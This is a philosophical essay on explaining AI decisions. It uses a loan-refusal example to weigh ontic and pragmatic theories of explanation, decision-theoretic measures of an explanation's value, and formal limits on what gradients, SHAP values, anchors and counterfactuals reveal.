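Ontic theorists have a strong argument that an explanation shouldn't be judged by whether its audience understands it. Craver imagines Jon telling his students that black holes inside the nerve cell produce the action potential. They follow the lecture with excitement and repeat it in the exam. Jon then gives another lecture in which everything is correct, but it baffles the class. If explaining meant being understood, the black hole story would be the better explanation, yet Craver says it gives the students only the illusion of understanding.

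A comforting falsehood could win in the same way. The lender might tell the applicant that it had reached its lending limit for the month. This would be clear, believable and easier to hear than being told she owes too much. But if she waited a month and applied again with the same income and debts, she would score 14 again. Povich repeats a similar complaint about Bas van Fraassen's theory, in which an explanation answers a why-question and context determines what counts as relevant. The complaint is that the theory limits relevance so little that it would permit astrological explanations in some contexts.

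This argument shows that being understood is not sufficient for a good explanation, but not that it is unnecessary. The black hole example fails Woodward's test too, because the dependence it describes isn't real. To refute the access condition, an ontic theorist needs an account that explains something even though its audience cannot follow it.

### When only a few can follow

Craver thinks it would be wrong to say that a phenomenon has no explanation just because the mechanism that produces it is too complex for any one person to understand. Scientists may need simulations and large databases to model such mechanisms. Craver cites work by Mary Hegarty showing that people struggle even with simple mechanisms once they have more than a handful of parts.

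The division of labour also provides a practical argument for this view. Suppose an engineer studies unit 17 in the lender's network, finds that it counts student loans twice, and corrects it. Later applicants with student loans then get fairer scores because of an explanation they have never heard and could not have followed.

This argument works well when the benefit comes from a repair. It works less well when the applicant has to act for herself, for example by deciding which debt to pay off. It also depends on an engineer being able to follow the account, so it shows only that some people don't need access to an explanation.

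In practice, mechanistic interpretability still needs people who can follow the mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that a network relies on but humans could never understand "alien concepts". They say the field's success depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They offer no argument that it is true. If it is false, the network's mechanisms will still explain its outputs in the ontic sense, but interpretability researchers will have no way to explain them to anyone.

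### Whether the audience comes first or last

Craver describes questions about communication as "downstream" of what counts as an explanation. Angela Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First*, argues that they are upstream. Any event depends on many things, and its causes stretch back indefinitely, so anyone who explains it must choose which dependences to describe. She thinks the right choice depends on what the audience wants to understand.

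Her main example is the vampire bat. Bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for group members that have not. The answer to why they share food concerns the evolution of cooperation, while the answer to why they regurgitate blood concerns anatomy. An ontic theorist can easily accept this, since these are different questions and each has its own answer in the world.

Potochnik therefore keeps the question fixed as why the bats share food selectively rather than not at all. Biologists who study natural selection want to know how sharing benefits the bats. Unsuccessful hunters risk starving, so bats that share do better because others share with them in return. Biologists who study inheritance want to know whether young bats get the habit from their genes or learn it from the bats that raise them. The answer that satisfies one group does not explain the sharing to the other. Potochnik argues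 that since the groups differ only in their interests, those interests must help determine what explains the sharing.

David Lewis would reply that the whole explanation is everything true about the causes, and that each group wants a different part of it. Potochnik answers that this gives scientists no guidance about which explanations to write. She adds that combining the two answers would make matters worse, because readers would wrongly infer from the details of inheritance that the advantage of sharing depends on them.

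That last point is the weakest part of her case. Extra details mislead only a reader who assumes that everything in an explanation matters, and Lewis could treat this as a fact about conversation. Potochnik herself leaves a full defence for later. An ontic theorist could also reply that the two groups are asking different questions in the same words. But it is hard to answer her simpler point that the causal facts alone do not determine which of them to include.

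A complete record of a neural network's calculations on one input is always available and amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this record is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They acknowledge that the best explanation depends on the concepts its users already have and what those users want to do with it.

Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide a network into parts. With different settings, a sparse autoencoder might find one feature for debt or separate features for mortgages and credit cards. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they assume that only one division is correct. Williams and colleagues question this assumption. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one, and which level matters most depends largely on their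 goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique.

### What an ontic theorist can concede

An ontic theorist can agree that usability is a further virtue of an explanation. Craver accepts that the structure of the world doesn't determine how to organise a lecture or build a usable model. He also allows simplified models. One that treats a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder is false in that respect, but it can still convey true information about how the fibre works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness for practical tasks as part of fruitfulness. So an ontic theorist can call the letter about unit 17 a true report that was no use to the person who received it.

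Potochnik concedes in return that the audience's interests don't change the facts, and that a successful explanation must describe a real dependence. She would therefore reject the letter about frequent job changes as firmly as Craver would.

Craver and Potochnik still disagree about whether anyone can identify the explanation before asking who wants it. Craver could say that the engineer and the applicant need different parts of one explanation, and that the engineer's account is deeper because it reveals more of the mechanism. On Potochnik's view, the engineer and the applicant may need different explanations. The sentence about debts of £5,000 could then be all the applicant needs, and adding unit 17 would make the explanation worse.

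They might well send her the same letter, but they would advise researchers differently. Researchers who follow Craver can work out the mechanism first and decide later how to present it. Those who follow Potochnik must first ask who wants the explanation and what that person is trying to understand.

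## The view that an explanation is judged by the decisions it improves

People who hold the pragmatic view of explanation call an explanation good to the extent that its audience decides better with it than without it. They think a trial is the right kind of test. For example, a lender that cannot choose between two letters explaining a refusal could send one to half of its refused applicants and the other to the rest, then see which group made better choices about their debts and their next applications.

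### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez (2019) provides some of the philosophy behind this view in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that researchers should stop looking for explanations, in the philosophical sense, of opaque models and instead ask what would help a particular person understand those models.

Philosophers of science normally require an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for a deep neural network's decisions, because nobody can trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Understanding requires less accuracy. A map of an underground railway gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, but these inaccuracies make the network easier for passengers to understand, as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls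 such representations "true enough", and whether one is true enough depends on its purpose. Páez therefore recommends studying an opaque model through a simpler one that approximates it, such as a small decision tree.

He also argues that the audiences for AI differ from those for science. A physics student can hope to master the experts' explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. The best simplified model for them depends on what they already know, what they want and how much time they have. Even a clear explanation may not persuade them to rely on the AI. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, so two doctors with the same information but different attitudes to risk may reasonably act differently.

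Páez's claim about truth now looks wrong. Researchers can trace a trained network's calculations despite the random choices made during training, and the circuit for the capital of Texas is a partial causal account of the kind he thought impossible. But such accounts are still hard to obtain, so approximations are often the best available. His point about audiences holds whether or not a causal account is available.

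### Research that someone can act on

Orgad and colleagues apply a similar standard to research. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. For example, a developer might find out which training examples harmed a model and remove them. Using the same finding only to improve another interpretability method would not count.

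They rate research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers say what to do, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to full instructions at the top. Validation is how much evidence they give that doing it helps. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that stores information under patterns in the text. They recommended no action, so their paper is low on both scales. Other researchers used the idea to edit individual facts in a model and tested the results, so their work is high on both.

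Orgad and colleagues turn the standard into a checklist for researchers:

1. Choose a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify the audience, and present the findings in terms that suit it.
3. State which decisions or changes the findings make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and show its effects.
5. Test the method on large models and realistic data.
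6. Check that the method beats simpler ones, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience explanations they can use.

Much current research would fail several of these checks. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Researchers often study small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word, and don't compare their methods with simpler ones. In AxBench, a benchmark that makes this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

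These methods are also hard to adopt. A user has to understand a model's internals and learn specialised software, so most people outside the field choose something easier. Even those who make the effort may not have access to the model's weights, which most methods require.

### Putting a number on an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, state the pragmatic view mathematically. They were responding partly to a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

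They start with a decision task in which a person must choose an action *a* without knowing the true state of the world, *s*. Each possible state has a prior probability *p*(*s*), and the utility *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score for taking action *a* in state *s*. Before choosing, the person receives a signal *V*, which may contain the case's features *X*, the model's prediction *Ŷ* and an explanation *Z*. The explanation is a function of the prediction and the features that the model used.

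They then imagine an ideal Bayesian user, who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. On seeing a particular signal *v*, she works out the probability of every state given that signal, *p*(*s* | *v*), and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Writing 𝔼 for an average, her expected score with the signal, *R*(*V*), and without any signal, *R*(∅), are

$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s\mid v)}\,u(a,s)\Bigr],\qquad R(\varnothing)=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}\,u(a,s)$$

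No one who has only the signal *V* can do better on average than *R*(*V*).

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and ordering no biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, here 0.5. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and that 70% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. Without seeing any X-rays, the ideal user would never order a biopsy, and would score 0.5. With the X-rays, she would order a biopsy whenever there was a shadow, and would average 0.7 on those patients and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.6 overall.

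The theoretic value of explanation is the difference between these two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretic}}=R(X)-R(\varnothing)=0.6-0.5=0.1$$

The explanation *Z* does not appear in this formula. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, so *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*). If she has every feature the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. A heatmap that marks the shadow does not help someone who has already seen the shadow and knows what it means. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that the recipient falls short of the ideal. The theoretic value measures how much anyone could gain by using the features perfectly, regardless of which explanation helped them.

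Guo and colleagues compare explanations by splitting this value into two parts. The first, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), is what an ideal user could gain from the explanation alone. The second, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*Z*), is what she would still have to get from the features.

Another quantity, the human-complementary value, leaves out whatever people already exploit. Let *H* stand for the decisions a person makes without the explanation, and *R*(*H*) for the score of an ideal user who sees only those decisions. Suppose the doctor misses half of the shadows and orders a biopsy whenever she notices one. Her decisions are then worth 0.55 to the ideal user, and

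$$\Delta_{\text{complementary}}=R(X)-R(H)=0.6-0.55=0.05$$

The part of this that a particular explanation could supply by itself is *R*(*H*, *Z*) − *R*(*H*).

The behavioural value is what real people gain. If *B* is their average score with the explanation and *B*₀ their average score without it,

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioural}}=B-B_0$$

If the heatmap helped the doctor notice four-fifths of the shadows, her score would rise from 0.55 to 0.58. The behavioural value would be 0.03 out of a possible 0.05.

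### What the calculations found

Guo and colleagues first applied the definitions to heart trouble, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any signal. A similar past case was more informative by itself than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation captured far less than the features did. Guo and colleagues had no record of real biopsy decisions, so they derived decisions from radiologists' reports with a fixed rule.

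They also reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants and ran a simulated audit. In the audit, the user was given descriptions of a small language model's most important sparse autoencoder features and had to judge whether the model had learned from toxic comments.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 (95% interval 7 to 13) |
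| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Judging whether book reviews are positive | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |
| Auditing a language model | One to five features | 0 to +4 |

The human-complementary value helps explain the pattern. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements lacked. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, though they applied it only after the results were known.

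In the audit, three features gave an ideal user nearly all the available information, but accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 with five. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the user, so the result does not show how much a human auditor would gain.

### The ideal user's advantages

No real person knows as much as the ideal user. If the ideal user were the refused applicant deciding whether to apply again, she would already know which incomes and debts the lender approves, so the sentence about debts of £5,000 would not help her, though it could help a real applicant get the loan. A high theoretic value may also depend on patterns in the data that no person could find or use.

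Guo and colleagues accept that real users fall short, and use the gap to diagnose problems. If the theoretic value is small, there is little reason to expect any explanation to help. If it is large but the behavioural value is small, people are not making full use of the explanation, and training or a clearer display might help. Occasionally the behavioural value is larger, which can happen when people without the explanation do worse than they would by always taking the best default action, whatever the details of the case. In such a task, just telling them how common each state is might improve their decisions.

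They also describe users with particular limitations. Some see the features imperfectly, like the doctor who misses shadows, and an explanation may give them the same information in a form that takes less effort. Some have accurate beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to follow the model. A user who has no idea how features or predictions relate to the truth has no basis for assessing an explanation. An explanation can help her only by giving direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This resembles Woodward's conclusion that people gain understanding only from what they can grasp.

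### What doctors and teachers say they would do

Calculations like these require someone to decide in advance which action an explanation should improve. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) instead asked users, interviewing nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock screen and described what they would want to know and what they would do with that information.

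The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action:

| Information | Actions that often followed |
|---|---|
| How this case's data led to the output | Identify options; consult someone |
| How different data would change the result | Anticipate outcomes; change a decision |
| The algorithm and its accuracy | Judge the model; ask for help |
| What its creators assumed about users | Decide whether to use the system |
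| Where the data came from | Set expectations; decide whether to use the system |
| Trusted outside sources, such as medical guidelines | Check the output; request more information |
| The qualifications of creators, experts and other users | Compare the output with other knowledge |
| Other users' experiences | Understand their choices; notice patterns |
| Who else is involved in the decision | Work out one's own responsibility; share the reasoning |
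| How to report a problem or get help | Take action outside the system |
| Consequences for the user | Set expectations; prevent harm |
| Consequences for patients, students and families | Talk to the people affected |

Participants mentioned trusted outside sources most often. Much of the information they wanted was about people and institutions, which no description of a mechanism would contain. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical query within about 20 minutes. A teacher who was told the model was 95% accurate did not know whether that was good, and asked what would happen to the other 5%.

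Of the 60 kinds of action, 30 were mental, such as comparing options or setting expectations, 17 took place in the outside world, and 13 involved using the AI system itself. Mental actions were also the most common in the interviews, with 2,190 instances, compared with 270 external actions and 200 uses of the system. Mansi and colleagues argue that researchers who count only visible actions will miss most of the effects of explanations.

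This correction is useful, but it makes actionability easier to achieve. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor replied, "I think I would trust the application more". By this definition, a persuasive explanation of a bad model would also count as actionable. The study also cannot show whether the information would improve decisions, because it asked fourteen people what they would do in an imagined situation. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative and expect other professions to differ.

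### Convenient falsehoods

If explanations are judged by whether they improve decisions, a false explanation can count as a good one. The letter that wrongly cited the applicant's "revolving utilisation ratio" led her to a loan. Pragmatists can dismiss that case as luck, because they judge a letter by its average effect on everyone who receives it.

Random highlighting revealed nothing about how the model had judged a review, yet average accuracy was 7 points higher with it, and the interval for that gain overlaps with the one for genuine highlighting. People seem to have made better decisions without learning anything true about the model from the highlighted words. Perhaps the highlighting made them read more carefully.

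The calculations for an ideal user do not require the explanation to be true either. Suppose a faulty heatmap lights up only for patients who have no shadow. An ideal user would know this, treat a blank heatmap as a warning and still score 0.6. A doctor who trusted the heatmap would order biopsies for the wrong patients, and only a test with real doctors would expose the fault.

Pragmatists disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Guo and colleagues hold that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding. Páez wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, and users to know where they stop working. He also thinks people need some grasp of how a model works, beyond knowing which inputs go with which outputs. A model that did well on past data may fail when conditions change, and he argues that without this grasp people can't be confident in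 it or assign blame for a harmful decision. He makes an exception for low-stakes uses, such as film recommendations, where the effort may not be worthwhile.

Orgad and colleagues make faithfulness one of the tests for research that aims to change a model. When an engineer intervenes on the parts an explanation identifies, the behaviour should change as predicted and other behaviour should not. For people who only use the output, they ask whether explanations are understandable and consistent and whether they improve performance. They treat faithfulness as a separate matter for these users, so their tests protect the engineer from unfaithful explanations better than they protect the applicant.

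Testing the same explanation on several decisions would give her some protection. "Pay off your credit card" may be good advice for one refused applicant but not for another whose only debt is a student loan. Guo and colleagues recommend a similar precaution when people disagree about utilities, which is to calculate the theoretic value under many scoring rules and keep the lowest result. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients.

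### Research that has no use yet

Requiring explanations to improve decisions could also discourage research whose uses nobody can foresee. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists discoveries that later proved useful. One is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Its discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

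Orgad and colleagues cite the same discovery and agree that exploratory work is essential. They want the field to keep track of usefulness without requiring every paper to be useful immediately. They add that applying a finding also tests it, since a successful repair is evidence that the researchers discovered something about the model and not a quirk of their method. They answer the objection that interpretability may never beat simpler tools by saying that the field is young, but they admit that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence.

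Their reply limits the standard considerably, because if exploratory work is exempt, a funder cannot use it to decide which untested idea to drop. The standard is more useful for judging established methods, which have had time to produce results.

Two large laboratories have nevertheless moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring its progress on them. The team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and judging them by how well they rebuilt activations from a few features, but concluded that it had learned far more from trying them on concrete tasks.

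A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers increasingly need to inspect activations to catch misbehaviour. His team still does some basic science. Both programmes mainly benefit developers who can see inside their models, rather than people like the refused applicant.

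## Whether a recipient needs facts the explanation leaves out

An applicant can understand every number in an explanation, as Woodward's argument from access requires, and still not know how the lender would treat a slightly different application. If the lender tells her that, at her present level of debt, each extra thousand pounds lowers her score by 2 points, she will probably conclude that paying off £3,000 would raise it from 14 to 20. She would be right about the invented lender, whose formula treats every thousand pounds of debt alike. Another lender might count only debt above £7,000. The same explanation would still be true, but paying off £3,000 would raise her score only to 16.

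She can't choose between these conclusions without a fact about the formula that the sentence leaves out. Günther and colleagues have worked out mathematically what a recipient must already know to learn anything about other cases from gradients, SHAP values, anchors or counterfactuals.

### Ruling out models

They start with the set 𝓕 of functions that the model could be, as far as the recipient knows. Suppose the applicant has narrowed the lender's formula to three candidates: *I* − 2*D*, *I* − *D* − 8 and *I* − *D*, where *I* is income and *D* is debt, both in thousands of pounds. She then learns that her score is 14, which rules out *I* − *D* because it would have given her 22. Next she learns that the gradient is +1 for income and −2 for debt, which leaves only *I* − 2*D*.

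In general, for a model *f*, a case *x*₀ and an explanation 𝓔(*f*, *x*₀), the two smaller sets are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

Some methods allow several correct explanations of the same function. The second set then contains every function for which the explanation she received would be correct.

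An explanation is non-trivial if it lets the recipient rule out at least one function they couldn't rule out before. "You scored 14 because the formula gives you 14" is perfectly faithful but trivial.

A recipient may be able to rule out some functions and still learn nothing about how the model treats other applicants. A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debts exceed £5,000, and gives the same output to all cases that reach the same leaf. The output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero for almost every applicant. Someone who already knows that the model is a tree learns from a zero gradient only that no jump occurs at exactly her own income or debt. She can rule out trees with a jump there, but the remaining trees could still treat any group of other applicants in every way that the excluded ones could.

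Günther and colleagues therefore set a second, stricter test. Draw *n* other cases at random and call this sample *S*. Each function gives a list of *n* outputs for these cases, and 𝓕|*S* stands for all the lists that the functions in 𝓕 can give. An explanation is informative if it has some chance of excluding a list:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

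In the example with three formulas, before seeing the gradient, the applicant can tell only that someone who earns £40,000 and owes £5,000 scored either 30 or 27. The gradient rules out 27, so it is informative. A method is informative for a class of functions if, given a large enough sample, it passes this test for every function in the class and almost every case. It is fully uninformative if it fails for every function, almost every case and every sample size.

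The result depends on what the recipient knew beforehand. If the applicant knows that the score is some linear function of income and debt, her score of 14 and the two gradients determine the whole formula. If she already knew the gradients too, she would learn nothing from them. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is fully uninformative if she knows only that the score is very close to a linear function, because tiny wiggles in the function can give it any slope at her exact position.

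### What a gradient is worth

Take a model with one input whose output at *x* = 1 is 0.5 and whose gradient there is 2. Following the slope for a distance of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the output at 1.1. How good this estimate is depends on how quickly the slope can change. If it changes at a rate of at most *β*, then at a distance *t* from the starting point it has changed by at most *βt*. Adding up these changes along the way gives a limit on the error:

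$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)(x-x_0)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2$$

The user receives the same explanation, an output of 0.5 and a slope of 2, whatever *β* is. If *β* is 4, she can conclude that the output at 1.1 lies within 0.02 of 0.7. If *β* is 1,000, she can conclude only that it lies within 5 of 0.7, which excludes nothing if the output is a probability. How useful the explanation is to her depends on *β*, which someone has to tell her.

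With no limit on *β*, she can't conclude anything about the model's outputs at other inputs. Suppose she suspects that the model is really a function *g* that also gives 0.5 at *x* = 1 but has a slope of −3 there. She picks any finite number of other inputs to check. Since none of them is exactly 1, there is a small gap around 1 that contains none of them. She can draw a function that has the true slope of 2 at *x* = 1, bends within the gap to meet *g*, and follows *g* everywhere else. This function fits everything she was told and matches *g* on every input she picked. The same method works for any *g*, so the gradient doesn't rule out any list of outputs at those inputs.

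A limit on how fast the slope changes would help her, but a limit on the slope itself would not, because the new function needs its unusual slope only over a tiny distance. If the gap extends 0.001 to the right of 1, the new function must go from a slope of 2 to one of −3 within that distance, so its slope must change at a rate of at least 5,000. With a limit of 4, that change would take a distance of at least 1.25. If *g* is a straight line, its output at 1.1 is 0.2, but the true output is at least 0.68, so she can exclude *g*.

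### The same result for other methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar theorems for the other methods. In each case, the recipient must know that the model belongs to the class in the right-hand column.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a known limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
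| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one for each feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
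| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. The refused applicant's values of −4 and −6 add up to −10, so she can work out that the average score is 24. But a tree of unlimited depth can have a separate tiny leaf, with any score, for each applicant in a finite sample, and still have scores outside the sample that bring the average back to 24. A tree of depth at most *K* has no more than 2^*K* leaves, so a large enough sample can use them all, leaving none to adjust.

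A similar trick works on anchors unless they are perfect. If a rule holds for 95% of the cases it covers, the exceptions could be anywhere among them, including the next few applicants. A perfect anchor has no exceptions, so an applicant who learns that the lender refuses everyone with an income of at most £30,000 and debts above £5,000 knows what will happen to everyone in that group, however complicated the model is.

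The nearest counterfactual is also an exception, for a related reason. For the refused applicant, it is an income of £31,200 with debts of £5,600, about £2,680 away from her own figures if income and debt count equally. Since no approved application is nearer, she knows that the lender would refuse every application within that distance. But she would rather know about approvals, and she still can't tell whether the lender would accept debts of £5,500 with the new income.

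In practice, programs use rules of thumb to search for a counterfactual and can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. A loan applicant learns about only one possible application from such a counterfactual, unless she also knows how fast the score can change. Suppose the lender tells her that with debts of £4,000 she would have scored 22, two points above the threshold, and that the score never changes by more than 2.5 points per thousand pounds. She can then be sure that the lender would approve any application that differs from that one by less than £800.

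Günther and colleagues prove that, for every class in the middle column, a recipient cannot make up for a weak explanation by collecting more of them. If a thousand applicants pooled their scores and gradients, they would learn a good deal from the scores, but the gradients would add nothing, because a function can match each gradient by bending only in a tiny region around that applicant's data point.

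Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one rule covers 10% of all applications and the lender refuses 95% of those. A narrower rule covers half of the same applications, and the lender refuses 90% of that half. Under either rule, the applications the lender does not refuse amount to 0.5% of all applications, so they must be the same ones. The lender therefore refuses every application that only the wider rule covers, and those applications form a perfect anchor.

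The missing fact can be supplied along with the explanation. A lender could report a gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that this is informative even for a class on which the gradient alone is not. The limit has to hold only near the applicant. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) takes up this idea for people affected by a model's predictions and examines whether they can use explanations to answer practical questions that matter to them. This approach assumes that someone can measure the limit.

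### How much certainty to ask for

Günther and colleagues do not think uninformative explanations are useless. A developer looking for a bug can treat a gradient as a hint, run the model on a few altered inputs and drop the idea if the results don't support it. The applicant can't run the model, so she may spend a year paying off the wrong debt before she discovers her mistake.

The theorems are also limited to tabular data, in which each case is a row of numbers. Text and language models are left for later work. The theorems assume that the features vary continuously, and the argument about SHAP relies on no two applicants sharing a value, but in real loan data many people declare an income of exactly £30,000.

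The test for being informative is also easy to pass. A gradient with a limit of 1,000 passes because it restricts the output very close to *x* = 1. At 1.006, the output must lie within 0.018 of 0.512. But this is no help to someone who wants to know the output at 1.1. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient, and they leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future research.

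The most important limit of the theorems is that they cover only conclusions drawn with certainty. Under the definitions, a function with an absurd spike next to the applicant counts as much as a smooth one, unless she can strictly rule it out. But nobody who uses a trained network seriously believes it might be any differentiable function. Most people expect similar applicants to get similar scores, and they are often right.

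Günther and colleagues suggest a version in which a user could rule functions out with high probability. Suppose a user has seen the output and slope at *x* = 1, is 95% sure that the slope changes at a rate of at most 4, and otherwise allows for a rate of up to 1,000. She can be at least 95% sure that the output at 1.1 lies between 0.68 and 0.72, but certain only that it lies between −4.3 and 5.7. Under this version, a thousand gradients that varied smoothly from one applicant to the next could also count as evidence that the model is smooth between those applicants, which the present definitions don't allow.

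Such a version would have to show where the 95% comes from. Researchers would need to measure how often training produces models this smooth, for a given design and kind of data. They would have to measure smoothness around a refused applicant's own application rather than average it over all inputs, because that is the region she cares about and the model may change most sharply near the threshold. They would also have to show that the explanation shifts her expectations by enough to affect a decision. Figures from honestly trained models might not apply to a lender's model if the lender chose it because its explanations looked harmless.

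### Facts about the applicant's life

A full description of the model would settle all these doubts about the score, but the applicant also has to do something about the score. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations that pick out a few features of a case are useful only if several unstated assumptions hold. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.

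Their example has two features, income and length of employment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender gives applicants 1 point for each £1,000 of income and 2 points for each year in their current job, and approves scores of 40 or more. Someone who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 36. The lender correctly tells her that an income of £34,000 would have been enough. She moves to a job that pays £35,000, but her length of employment resets to zero and her score drops to 35. If she had stayed another year and received a £2,000 rise, she would have scored 40.

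The lender's advice was true if nothing else changed, but hardly anyone can change their income without changing something else. The advice also left out what the applicant must not do, and she may not have known that the lender looked at her length of employment.

A second assumption concerns how to compare features such as income and years of employment. A program needs a common scale for them to find the nearest counterfactual, and it usually bases that scale on the spread of the training data. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for a particular applicant to raise their income or add a year of employment.

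The third is that the features matter only for this decision. Someone about to move to a job with better health insurance would be foolish to stay in his current one just to show a lender a longer length of employment.

The last group of assumptions concerns the model. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could lose what she had gained. Lenders also retrain their models, and the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. Loans also come with different interest rates, so a borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheap one.

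The lender could easily fill some of these gaps, for example by adding a sentence about length of employment. But it doesn't know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or is planning to move, and it could find out only by intruding on her privacy. It could instead offer her many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, and let her choose with her own circumstances in mind. Barocas and colleagues point out that with enough counterfactuals or trials, she could work out the whole model, which most lenders want to keep secret. They argue from examples and don't measure how often applicants go wrong in these ways, so the size of the problem is unclear.

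### Mistaking the model for nature

Scientists face a different gap when they use explanations of a model to learn about the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how nature works. Accuracy means that the model's outputs match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation correctly describes the model, but the model could still reach its outputs in a different way from nature.

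They argue from three cases, the first of which is real. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported on neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that radiographers use to tell left from right. The images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources, which used different markers. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. On images from new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

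The explanations in this case were accurate, but they showed the markers the same way as signs of lung disease. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In the second case, the misleading feature always accompanies the disease. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table in every hospital that anyone can test. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the lungs would then make identical predictions on all the available data, so further testing on such data could not distinguish them. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, but the data include no such patient. Researchers would have to create an example, perhaps by adding signs of disease to an image of a healthy patient, and they would already need to know what disease looks like to do so.

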